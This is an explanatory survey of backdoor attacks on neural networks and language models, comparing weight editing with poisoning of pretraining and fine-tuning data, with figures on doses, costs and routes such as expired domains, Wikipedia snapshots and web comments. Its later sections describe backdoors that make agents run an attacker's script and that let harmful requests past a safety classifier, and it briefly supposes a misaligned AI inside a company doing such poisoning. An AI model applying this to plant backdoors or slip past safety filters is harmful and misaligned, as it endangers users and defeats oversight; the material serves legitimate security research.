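# The compute, data and access needed to backdoor a model: editing its weights compared with poisoning its training data

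## Backdoors and the ways to put one into a model

A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a word, a phrase or a pattern of pixels. Without the trigger the model works normally, so ordinary testing rarely finds the backdoor. The hidden behaviour can be as minor as mislabelling a photograph, but a language model that operates a user's computer could run a command that lets an intruder in. Security researchers have studied backdoors in neural networks since 2017 and know several ways to plant one. These methods differ greatly in the file access, example data, computing time and skill they require, and in what an attacker must do to get the result into other people's hands.

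### Weights, training and a sticker on a stop sign

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. In the simplest design, each layer computes φ(Wx + b). Here x is the list of numbers from the previous layer, φ is a simple function such as "replace negative values with zero", and W and b hold fixed numbers called the model's weights, or parameters. The first layer receives the input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and the last produces a score for each possible answer. The weights and the layout of the layers (the architecture) together determine everything the network computes. An image classifier may have a few million weights, and a large language model may have many billions.

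Training sets a model's weights. A program runs the network on examples with known answers, measures the error, and calculates the gradient, which shows the direction to change each weight to reduce that error. It then changes the weights slightly in that direction and repeats the process. Training from scratch takes a lot of computation, so most developers start with weights that somebody else has trained and continue training them on a smaller set of their own examples, which is called fine-tuning. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which introduced backdoors in image classifiers, reports that for the image models of the time, training from scratch took weeks on many processors and fine-tuning took a few hours on one.

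Their best-known example is a network that finds and classifies American traffic signs. Gu and colleagues took some of its training images, pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note onto the signs, relabelled the altered stop signs as speed limits, and trained the network on the mixture. On ordinary signs it did about as well as an honestly trained one, 89.3% correct against 90.0%. When a stop sign carried the yellow square, the network called it a speed limit 90.3% of the time. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network reported a speed limit with 95% confidence. (They took the note off again afterwards.)

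Nearly all later work reports an attack success rate and a clean accuracy. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted, and clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. For the success rate, Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, count only triggered inputs whose true label differs from the attacker's target, because otherwise a correct answer could be counted as a successful attack. They also record how often the model picks the target label when there is no trigger.

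One of the study's tests shows why a high attack success rate proves little on its own. The model sorts news articles into four equally common categories, and the attacker wants it to answer "Sports" whenever an article contains the trigger word "flag". A broken model that always answered "Sports" would have a perfect attack success rate, but its clean accuracy (its accuracy on articles without the trigger) would be 25%. After one of the successful attacks, the model labelled every triggered article "Sports", but its clean accuracy fell only from 94.79% to 94.50%, and it mislabelled fewer than 1% of the ordinary articles from other categories as "Sports".

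### Three routes into the weights

Every backdoor of this kind ends up in the model's weights. The methods of putting it there differ in what the attacker changes and who trains the model.

In third-party poisoning, the attacker never handles the model, but places corrupted examples in data that someone else will use for training. The victim runs the training, which is the most compute-intensive part, because it takes repeated passes through the whole dataset. The threat model in *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) is typical: the attacker spreads malicious code samples through public repositories and needs no access to the victim's private data, training machines or parameters. The number of corrupted examples can be small. Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image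 Classifiers*, simulated a tampered public dataset. Their standard dose for a collection of about 4,000 flower photographs was fewer than 100 doctored pictures, or roughly 2%. At the standard dose, several combinations of network and trigger across the study's two datasets gave success rates above 60%. The poisoned share can be even smaller for language models, as Souly and colleagues found with 250 documents.

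In attacker-run fine-tuning, the attacker uses the same sort of corrupted examples but also does the training. The attacker downloads a public model, trains the copy on a poisoned set until the backdoor works, and passes the altered model on. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the obvious version, in which the attacker takes the model from a model hub (a public site for sharing models, such as Hugging Face) and uploads the altered copy under a similar name. The attacker pays for the processors, and the cost depends on the model's size but is modest for small models. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a language model of about half a billion weights on poisoned news articles with a peak of less than 14 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a single consumer card can supply.

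Direct weight editing skips the ordinary training run. The attacker calculates which weights to change, or works it out by hand, and writes in the new values. This overlaps slightly with fine-tuning. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) computes its edit from a formula but can then refine it with a few hundred gradient steps on only the few neurons it altered. Although this involves a tiny amount of training, it still counts as editing because most of the work is choosing what to change.

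### Who pays for the training

Papers on backdoors commonly report that editing is far cheaper than poisoning, but this is true only when the poisoner pays for training. An attacker who rents a processor to train a corrupted copy of a model can save most of that money by editing the weights instead. Editing saves no training costs for an attacker who leaves corrupted files where a company's data collection will pick them up, because that attacker doesn't pay for the training.

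Nearly all published comparisons measure weight editing against fine-tuning run by the attacker, even where the wording suggests a broader comparison. In *BadEdit*, for instance, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) wrote that existing attacks on language models, including data poisoning, need huge computing resources, but the baseline they timed was their own 2.2-hour fine-tuning run. Zeng and colleagues describe their saving more carefully, as relative to full training or fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues give memory figures for the fine-tuned models but not for the edits, and they warn against treating the number of changed weights as a measure of computation. Finding an edit that changes 0.02% of a model's weights can still take a lot of computation.

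The resources needed for weight editing and for poisoning can be compared directly in one setting, when the victim has hired the attacker to train the model. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) assume this setting in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. The attacker would have to run any poisoned training themselves, so they benefit from a quicker method.

These cases have been mixed together since BadNets. Gu and colleagues considered a dishonest supplier, either a firm to which the user outsources training or someone who publishes a model in an online repository. Their threat model let this supplier do anything to the training procedure, including setting the returned parameters "by hand", but they mostly poisoned the training data. Because the user fixes the architecture, the attacker cannot add a separate trigger detector and has to find weights that both perform the intended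 task and respond to the trigger. Training on corrupted examples finds such weights automatically. Later researchers kept using poisoned data, and some of them replaced the dishonest supplier with outsiders who could only tamper with data. Hong and colleagues then argued that a backdoor is a goal and poisoning only one method of achieving it, and that researchers who designed defences against poisoning had underestimated what a supplier could do.

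Reese and colleagues wrote the final report of TrojAI, a programme on hidden backdoors that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2020. They divide attacks into data poisoning, "model weight poisoning" by someone with direct access to the weights, and architecture backdoors, which are built into the network's design. The programme set architecture backdoors aside because a buyer can compare a model's design with the published one and ask about any difference.

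This taxonomy sorts attacks by what the attacker alters, which helps a defender decide where to look, but it doesn't separate them by who runs the training. Fine-tuning a downloaded model on corrupted examples therefore counts as data poisoning, as does tampering with web data, which requires no computation from the attacker. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the distinction that matters for the resources an attack needs. It classifies attackers by access and excludes large-scale poisoning of pretraining data, partly because that requires such different resources and capabilities.

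Papers label these attacks inconsistently. In 2020, for example, Kurita and colleagues published an attack that fine-tuned a language model on poisoned examples before release. Wang and colleagues classify it as training-data poisoning. *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (2026) calls it "weight poisoning" in its related-work table and lists it under training-time poisoning. The 2026 survey of fine-tuning describes it as direct manipulation of pretrained weights. Judged by who trains and who pays, it is attacker-run fine-tuning.

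### What an attacker has to supply

The table compares how much access, data, computation, skill, and work to get the result into use each route usually requires.

| | Third-party poisoning | Attacker-run fine-tuning | Direct weight editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Influence over data the victim will collect | A copy of the model, and a way to make the victim run the altered version | The same as for fine-tuning |
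| Data | Corrupted examples that pass unnoticed among the victim's own | A poisoned training set | From none to a few hundred examples |
| Computation | Close to none for the attacker | A whole training run | Usually forward passes, sometimes a short optimisation |
| Skill | Guessing how the victim will filter and use the data | Routine machine-learning practice | Close knowledge of the network, or a tool that has it |
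| Getting it into use | The victim must collect the data and train on it | The victim must adopt the altered model | The same as for fine-tuning |

Access needs the most careful definition, because the word covers several powers. White-box access is the ability to read a model's architecture and weights, which everyone has for an openly published model. Write access is the ability to change the weights a victim will run, or to get the victim to run a changed copy. Anyone can edit a downloaded copy on a laptop, but that alone affects no one else. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), the attacker needs to read and write the full weight file, for example through a compromised publishing account, but doesn't need to see the victim's queries or the model's outputs. Wang and colleagues assume write access and ask what a language model can do with it, so their results concern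 the difficulty of the edit, not the difficulty of gaining access to the file.

Adapters, small files of extra weights that change a large model's behaviour when loaded with it, are a halfway case. An attacker can publish a corrupted adapter without replacing the main model, but users still have to choose to load it. The survey of fine-tuning treats this as a separate kind of access and lists another for customers of commercial fine-tuning services, who can upload training data and see outputs but cannot read the weights.

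The numbers of examples used in weight editing and data poisoning are also not directly comparable. Hong and colleagues used 50 to 250 samples to guide their edits, while the poisoned training they compared against corrupted 5–20% of the training set. The editing samples stay on the attacker's own machine, but a poisoned example in a public dataset has to get past any filtering the victim does and then influence the model despite being mixed in with thousands or billions of others.

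Computation is naturally measured in forward passes (single runs of a model on an input, without training) and GPU-hours (hours of use of one graphics processor). Both are easier to price than skill, which researchers seldom try to price. A procedure that took specialists months to devise may take someone else an afternoon to repeat once it is public, and less if software can carry it out on request. The resource figures in papers also tend to cover only the run that worked, not the failed attempts before it.

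### Reaching the victim, surviving, firing

A planted backdoor harms nobody until three things have happened. The corrupted data or altered weights must reach a victim. The behaviour must survive whatever the victim does to the model next. Then it must fire when the trigger appears. Each step depends on the one before, so for any single victim the chances multiply:

P(success) = P(reach) × P(survive, given reach) × P(fire, given both)

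Suppose, for illustration, that an altered model has a 1% chance of adoption by a given company, a 50% chance of surviving that company's fine-tuning, and a 98% attack success rate. The overall chance of a successful attack on that company is then 0.49%. Raising the attack success rate to 100% would increase this only to 0.50%, while doubling the chance of adoption would double it. Published attack success rates measure only the last of these factors, usually under the researchers' own conditions, so they are a poor guide to the danger when the other factors are small or unknown. But an attacker who uploads a model to a popular hub can reach many potential users. At 0.49% each, a thousand of them would yield about five victims on average.

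Accuracy on clean inputs mainly affects whether a backdoored model reaches users. In the BadNets threat model, the user tests the delivered network on private examples and rejects it if its accuracy is below a target, so a backdoor that lowers accuracy too far will fail. Gu and colleagues found that as the share of poisoned images in their handwritten-digit training set rose, the trigger became more reliable but accuracy on clean images fell. Even a model accurate enough to pass the test must be one that somebody wants to use. Researchers have shown that an attacker can upload a tampered language model to Hugging Face under a name resembling a trusted one. However, Reese and colleagues reported in January 2026 that they knew of no hidden triggers in real-world use, and that the TrojAI detection methods had found no coordinated attack among the models in public repositories.

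Further training weakened many early backdoors. Truong and colleagues had a simulated victim continue training the model on a small, clean dataset, a quarter the size of the tampered one. A few passes over this data made most of the backdoors ineffective without hurting ordinary accuracy, although one architecture still responded to a black-square trigger almost 20% of the time. Gu and colleagues saw a similar result when they retrained their American sign detector to classify Swedish signs. The original network had misread more than nine in ten triggered signs. After retraining, accuracy was 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on triggered ones, so the trigger still lowered accuracy, but by much less.

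They recovered some of the backdoor's effect by editing the weights directly. Before the retraining, they multiplied the connections feeding the trigger-sensitive neurons by 20, which cut accuracy on triggered signs to 45.1% but also lowered accuracy on clean signs by more than six points. The founding paper on poisoned data therefore already included a small amount of direct weight editing, meant to help the backdoor survive retraining. Zeng and colleagues point out that people who run open models often use a version that someone has compressed to lower numerical precision, fine-tuned or merged with another model. This makes it easier to circulate an altered copy, but it also means that a backdoor in the original release may be altered further before anyone runs it.

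A backdoor fires only if someone or something puts the trigger into the input, and a firing rate measured on triggered inputs doesn't measure how likely that is. Zeng and colleagues note that when a language model drives other software, a malicious command remains harmless text unless it arrives in exactly the format that software expects. The command's effect also depends on permissions. For example, a command to send files elsewhere achieves little on a machine with no network access.

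The hardest part for the attacker depends on the route. An attacker who edits or fine-tunes a copy of a model can test the trigger as often as necessary before release, but must then get someone to use the model. In third-party poisoning, the victim is already committed to using the trained model, but the attacker has to hope that the corrupted examples get into the dataset, that there are enough of them, and that the behaviour they teach survives all later training.

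## Poisoning the pretraining data of a large language model

Pretraining is the first and longest stage in making a large language model. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, most of it copied from the public web. Developers then post-train it on much smaller, more carefully chosen datasets to teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Since anyone can publish a web page, the pretraining data is the easiest part for a stranger to influence. Until recently, researchers thought the size of pretraining datasets gave large models some protection, because one attacker's pages would make up a tiny share of the total.

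### From a percentage to a count

Earlier studies of pretraining attacks assumed the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) used 0.1% in its main experiments and found that one simple backdoor still worked at 0.001%. Its models varied in size but all trained on the same number of tokens, so a given percentage was always the same amount of poisoned data. The results therefore couldn't show whether the attack's success depended on the percentage or the amount.

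Developers normally train larger models on more data. A widely used rule, Chinchilla-optimal training, calls for about 20 tokens per parameter. If an attacker had to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, the amount of poisoned data needed would grow in proportion to the model's size.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether backdooring larger models trained on more data takes more poisoned documents. The team, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and the team inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned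 documents at random positions in each. They ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it during pretraining, before the model had learned to follow instructions. They gave each model 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its outputs, a measure of how unpredictable the text is. When the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was visibly broken.

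The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The threshold lies somewhere between 100 and 250, but the experiments tested no intermediate number. Models of different sizes also learned the backdoor at similar points in training, after training on about the same number of poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text they had processed.

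The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard dataset, which had 12 billion tokens, and 0.00016% of the largest model's, which had 260 billion. The last column of the table shows how many documents of the same length an attacker would need to fill 0.1% of each dataset.

| Model | Training tokens | Share taken by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
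|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

In the experiment, the attacker's task was no bigger for the largest model than for the smallest, whereas under the old assumption it would have grown about 22-fold. A larger corpus may even help the attacker, because it draws on more sources that an outsider can write to.

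### Why clean text does not drown the poison

Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution. The trigger's rarity probably matters too. Clean documents hardly ever contain it, so training on them does little to weaken the backdoor directly.

The team checked the pattern with another backdoor, which made Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, switch from English to German. They resumed training from a checkpoint saved halfway through the original run and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. The same was true when they poisoned fine-tuning data instead. Packing many poisoned examples into one batch, the group of examples used for a single weight update, made each one less effective. The researchers suspect a model needs a certain number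 of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

The percentage of poisoned text still matters to an attacker who wants to make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted larger fractions of the training text and measured perplexity on clean text. The damage Δ grew with the poisoned fraction ε roughly as Δ ≈ Cε^a, where C and a depend on the model and on how long it has trained. At the tiny fractions in the table, a law of this form predicts very little general damage, which suits an attacker planting a backdoor.

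Earlier proofs that a backdoor attack would work required the attacker either to poison a large number of examples or to know the whole clean dataset. In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved that one poisoned example can be enough for linear models and for simple layered networks, even if the attacker has never seen the other training examples.

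The argument is easiest to follow for a linear classifier, which multiplies an input x by a weight vector f and answers "yes" if the score fᵀx is zero or more. Training minimises

½‖f‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − y fᵀx)

where y is +1 or −1 according to the correct answer, and C now sets how heavily errors count. The attacker adds one example, x_p, with label +1 and length r, pointing in a random direction. In a space of many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given data point. If τ is the largest cosine between the poison and any of the n clean examples, and none of those is longer than R, then all of them together can pull against the poison by at most CnτRr. Now suppose the classifier has failed to learn the poison, so that fᵀx_p is below 1. The poison then contributes its full pull, Cr², and

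fᵀx_p ≥ C(r² − nτRr)

If r is large enough to bring the right-hand side up to 1, the supposition leads to a contradiction, so the classifier must have learned the poison. Solving for r gives the paper's condition, r > ½(nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C)). To trigger the backdoor, the attacker adds B copies of x_p to an input, where B is the largest absolute score the model gives. Even an input that scored −B then scores at least zero, so the classifier outputs "yes".

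One example is therefore enough, but it may have to be very unusual. With 1,000 training examples and τ = 0.1, the formula requires a poison more than 100 times as long as the longest clean example, though much shorter ones worked in experiments on standard datasets. The attacker must also know the bound on the inputs, the size of the training set, the learning algorithm and its settings, the architecture and the range of outputs. For layered networks, the proof also requires a limit on how sharply the output can change near the poison. Peinemann and colleagues do not address whether anyone would notice such an example. The proof is hard to apply to language models, because someone writing a web page can choose the words but can't make a document 100 times longer in this geometric sense. It shows that a backdoor doesn't always take many examples, but it doesn't explain why 250 documents worked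 on a language model and 100 didn't.

### Getting the text into a corpus

Souly and colleagues added the poisoned documents directly to the training datasets. An attacker without that access has to publish them online and wait for a crawler (a program that downloads web pages in bulk) to collect them, and most of what crawlers collect is never used to train a model.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) was the first close study of how an attacker could get poisoned data into a training set. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Some of the addresses are on expired domains, which anyone can buy and use to serve different pictures. For $60 a year, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. They bought some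 domains, but only to count visitors, and over six months they logged more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

Carlini and colleagues also described an attack on Wikipedia, which supplies text to many language models. Volunteers usually remove vandalism quickly, but developers train on periodic snapshots. The snapshot program visited articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could edit a page shortly before the program reached it. Without making any edits, they estimated that at least 6.5% of such edits would end up in the English snapshot. If 250 documents are enough, an attacker would need about 3,850 attempts, although they expected rate limits and bans to hinder large-scale editing.

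Both vulnerabilities have partial fixes. Six of the image datasets now publish digital fingerprints of their pictures, so that a downloader can reject any that have changed. This also rejects pictures with harmless changes. Of 3.3 million pictures in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the original exactly. The proposed fixes for Wikipedia are to visit articles in random order or to hold each snapshot back until editors have had time to correct it. Neither approach works well for Common Crawl, the public web archive that supplies most of the text in many pretraining corpora, because it has no trusted original to compare against and no editors to correct it.

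Ordinary web pages have since received more attention. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for text that an attacker posts in the comment sections of other people's sites. They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl. In the stored copies they replaced real comments with short questions and answers, then ran the pages through the software behind Dolma 3, an openly documented training corpus. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and the filters for format, language and quality passed 5.5% of the pages that were left. The overall chance is

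0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 into the corpus. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million. Most attempts would end immediately because the page has no comment section, and only about 6,500 would involve posting anything. Filtering out duplicate documents made no difference.

These figures come from a simulation. The researchers posted nothing on live sites, where spam protection might have stopped them, and AI companies' private filters may be stricter or looser than the public ones. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, far shorter than the documents Souly and colleagues used, so it isn't clear that 250 of them would have the same effect. Some developers also have another language model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' test, this rewriting removed the signal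 from gibberish-style poison, but about two-thirds of the false claims written in natural prose came through.

Opponents of generative AI run tools that feed crawlers faulty text and code, or trap them in endless mazes of machine-generated pages. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched Common Crawl for these tools' output and found 564 distinct documents from the first half of 2026. All came from three sites run by the tools' own developers, and five other sites the researchers checked had contributed none. Only 14 of the documents came from Poison Fountain, a service built to corrupt training data, and most of the others were rambling text from a maze. One maze page, captured in early 2025, had reached FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset.

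None of this was an attempt to plant a backdoor, and one page in FineWeb is far short of 250 documents that share a trigger. But 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code passed a standard public filter, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub, even though human reviewers found errors in 66.5% of a sample of Poison Fountain's code. The filters check whether a document looks like normal code or prose, not whether it is correct, so a plausible page with a trigger in it could also pass.

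### Later training and more harmful behaviour

Souly and colleagues tested whether the German-switching backdoor survives further training. When they continued pretraining on clean text alone, for at least 1,700 more updates in the main test, the attack success rate fell slowly. How fast it fell depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they tried only three mixtures, too few to show a rule. In a related test, the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in clean training lowered the success rate by about the same amount. Clean training also made the backdoor more precise, as the model soon stopped reacting to phrases that merely resembled the trigger, which it sometimes did right after poisoning.

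Training aimed at the behaviour worked much better. The researchers fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for teaching a model to refuse harmful requests. The attack success rate dropped to almost zero, and a developer in this scenario could do the same training without knowing the trigger. The test favoured the defender because the examples directly opposed what the backdoor did. The paper does not claim that its pretraining backdoors would survive the post-training of a real product.

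Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) addressed both open questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* by testing whether a harmful backdoor survives a full course of clean post-training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then turned them into agents that type commands on a user's computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. With 0.1% of the training tokens poisoned and file paths containing an AI company's name as the trigger, the largest agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts. It issued the command on 50.9% of individual tries on average. Post-training did not remove the behaviour, and standard tests of ability did not reveal it.

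That took around 500,000 documents, though, and the effect was much weaker with fewer. To test smaller doses, the researchers used a different trigger, a rare string of characters, and trained one model per dose. At 0.1%, the agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 20.0% of prompts. At 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, it did so on 1.4%. These short documents held about 500,000 tokens in total, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably made Souly and colleagues' models produce gibberish. The comparison is rough because Hu and colleagues measured success after post-training, while Souly and colleagues measured it before, but it suggests that 250 documents would not be enough for this kind of attack.

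Documents that stated in ordinary prose what should happen when the trigger appears gave the 92.7% result, while the same number of tokens of sample conversations showing the behaviour gave 3.2%. A document count is therefore of little use without a description of what the documents contain.

Results from fine-tuning also suggest that complicated behaviour needs more examples. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 runs with a backdoor that made a model secretly call an outside program. The backdoor never worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples and often worked from about 1,000. The share of poisoned examples was not consistently related to success. So a roughly fixed number of poisoned examples may well be enough for harmful behaviour, though the number would be higher than 250.

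The effect on the largest models is less clear. Souly and colleagues stopped at 13 billion parameters, and leading models are far larger. In Hu and colleagues' experiments with the file-path trigger, the attack grew stronger with model size, from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest, and they expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. By contrast, Graf and colleagues trained models to favour one brand over another and found that fine-tuning removed more of the bias in larger models. About 40% of the effect survived at 65 million parameters, and less than 15% at 1.3 billion. The results might differ because plenty of clean text compares Boeing with Airbus, while almost none concerns Hu and colleagues' trigger and its command. Neither team tested a model near the size of today's largest. Many developers also now train on high-quality data between pretraining and post-training,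 and nobody has measured how this stage affects planted text.

### What this route requires

As in other third-party poisoning, the attacker needs no access to the model, only the ability to publish text where a crawler will find it. A simple behaviour may take just 250 poisoned documents, while a dangerous one may take hundreds of thousands. The attacker has to publish many more poisoned documents than the model will be trained on.

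The victim supplies the compute for training, which can be substantial. Hu and colleagues' largest model took 4.5 days of pretraining on 16 GPUs, or about 1,700 GPU-hours. An attacker who copies a published design, or is willing to plant untested text, only has to write and post the documents. To test a new design beforehand, the attacker would have to pretrain models too. Souly and colleagues pretrained 72 models to establish the figure of 250 documents.

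An attacker who poisons pretraining data gives up control over which models are trained on it and when. Web archives keep pages for years, so a document posted today might enter a corpus next month or long afterwards, and the developer who uses it may not be the one the attacker had in mind. Once a crawler has stored the page, the attacker can't change the trigger or the behaviour in that copy, and can only wait for new models to come out and try the trigger on each one.

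## Poisoning the fine-tuning data

A backdoor planted during fine-tuning goes through fewer later stages of training that could weaken it than one planted during pretraining. Fine-tuning datasets are also smaller, usually holding thousands of examples rather than billions of words. But an attacker can't get examples into most of them by posting a web page. The attacker has to supply examples to whoever is doing the fine-tuning, or download an open model and fine-tune it themselves. Only an attacker who adds to someone else's dataset has to keep the number of poisoned examples small enough to escape notice.

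### Supplying examples to someone else

Developers fine-tune models on example conversations bought from contractors, public instruction sets and what their users type, and an attacker could poison any of these. Souly and colleagues mention infiltrating a contractor, but add that researchers have studied the practicality of this much less than that of poisoning web data.

Their own fine-tuning experiments measured how many examples such a person would need. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to refuse harmful questions unless a trigger phrase followed. Each dataset contained harmless examples, harmful questions with refusals, and an equal number of harmful questions with the trigger and real answers. The datasets ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples in total. As in pretraining, whether the backdoor worked depended on the number of poisoned examples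 and hardly at all on the amount of clean data.

They summarised the results with a fitted curve:

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^p)

Here n is the number of examples in the dataset and p is the number of poisoned ones. As p grows, 0.86^p shrinks towards zero and the success rate levels off at 86%, whatever n is. Two datasets give the same success rate when 0.86^p × ln n is the same for both. Going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 multiplies ln n by 5/3, so by this formula the larger dataset needs only ln(5/3) ÷ ln(1/0.86), or about 3.4, more poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit about as well, so the exact figure is not reliable outside the range they tested.

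The number of poisoned examples needed also stayed roughly constant for GPT-3.5-turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's commercial service. A backdoor that switched the model's answers to German succeeded more than 80% of the time with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. At the largest size, that is less than 0.1% of the data.

The number of poisoned examples needed can vary a good deal with how the victim trains, which an outsider can't control. When the researchers cut the learning rate (the size of each weight change) to a sixteenth, the number needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. Poison worked best when it was spread evenly through the data. If it all came first, enough clean fine-tuning afterwards brought the success rate close to zero. Putting it all last failed if the learning rate tapered off towards the end, as it commonly does.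 Training against the behaviour also helped, as it had with the pretraining backdoor. About 100 German questions with English answers pushed the success rate on GPT-3.5-turbo below 30%.

### An insider and a safety filter

Employees have easier access to training data than contractors do. In *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) studied what a malicious insider at an AI company, or a misaligned AI working there, could do to a safety filter. A constitutional classifier is a separate model that screens conversations with a chatbot and flags content that breaks a written set of rules. Anyone who knew the trigger for a backdoor in the classifier could get a harmful request past it.

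The team fine-tuned Qwen3 8B, an open model, to recognise requests related to biological harm. They used datasets of roughly 8,000, 16,500 and 33,000 examples and added 0, 8, 16 or 32 poisoned examples to each. Each poisoned example was a harmful request with the trigger in front and the label "harmless". Thirty-two were enough to get close to 100% of triggered requests past the model at every dataset size. Those 32 examples made up 0.4% of the smallest dataset and 0.1% of the largest.

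The backdoor also made classifiers easier to fool with prompt injections, which are passages that try to make an AI system ignore its instructions. The trigger looked rather like a prompt injection, so the classifier had partly learned to respond to such text in general as it did to the trigger. Testers hired to break the filter might notice this weakness, which could expose the insider. Adding correctly labelled prompt injections to 1% of the training examples often removed the weakness without raising the number of poisoned examples. Adding harmful requests with a near miss of the trigger and the correct label also helped in many cases, but it raised the requirement from 32 poisoned examples to 256, plus 256 near misses.

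Bowers and colleagues then repeated the test on Claude Haiku 4.5 with Anthropic's internal classifier data. With 32 poisoned examples, 67 of 100 triggered requests got through, and with 128 all of them did. Neither model became much easier to fool by other means. However, they trained only one model per dose and tested with fixed sets of attacks. Human testers, who adapt as they go, might have found more that worked. The insider's main advantage is access, since someone who can write to the dataset could also hide an exception for a secret phrase in the software around the classifier. Bowers and colleagues think poisoning might appeal mainly because companies may review data less carefully than code.

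### Choosing the examples

In nearly all of this work, the researchers picked the poisoned examples at random. Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) found in *Pick Your Poison* that the choice of examples matters a great deal when there are very few of them. They gave LLaMA-3-8B three backdoors, which made it refuse harmless requests, write a destructive command, or agree to harmful requests. With the model, clean data and number of poisoned examples fixed, the attack success rate ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which examples were used.

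Good examples are hard to find one at a time because they work in combination. For the refusal backdoor, the researchers built up a set by testing every possible addition and keeping the best. The success rate was still 0% with two examples, then rose to 33% with three and 76% with four. Four copies of the single best example gave 0%. So an attacker has to compare whole sets, and the only sure way to test a set is to fine-tune a model on it and try the trigger.

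The SAILS method reduces this testing. The attacker first tests 500 random sets, each with a full fine-tuning run. A small language model then learns to predict from a set's text how well it will work. This predictor scores 500,000 new sets, which takes little compute, and the attacker tests ten of them, mostly the highest-scoring. The attacker adds the results to the predictor's training data and repeats the cycle until the budget runs out.

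On the small version of the benchmark, with two to five poisoned examples among 100 or 200 clean ones, each test took about three minutes on an Nvidia H200 data-centre GPU. At that rate, the 1,500 tests in the main comparison take about 75 hours. This is close to Muhamed and colleagues' estimate of 76 GPU-hours for one small benchmark, which they say costs about $75 to $150. The table gives the attack success rate for several selection methods.

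| How the attacker chooses | Fine-tuning runs | Refusal | Destructive command | Harmful compliance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random set, untested | 0 | 4% | 39% | 28% | 24% |
| Best of 1,500 random sets | 1,500 | 39% | 76% | 52% | 56% |
| Best of 1,500 sets ranked by scoring examples singly | 1,500 | 58% | 68% | 41% | 56% |
| SAILS | 1,500 | 72% | 92% | 67% | 77% |

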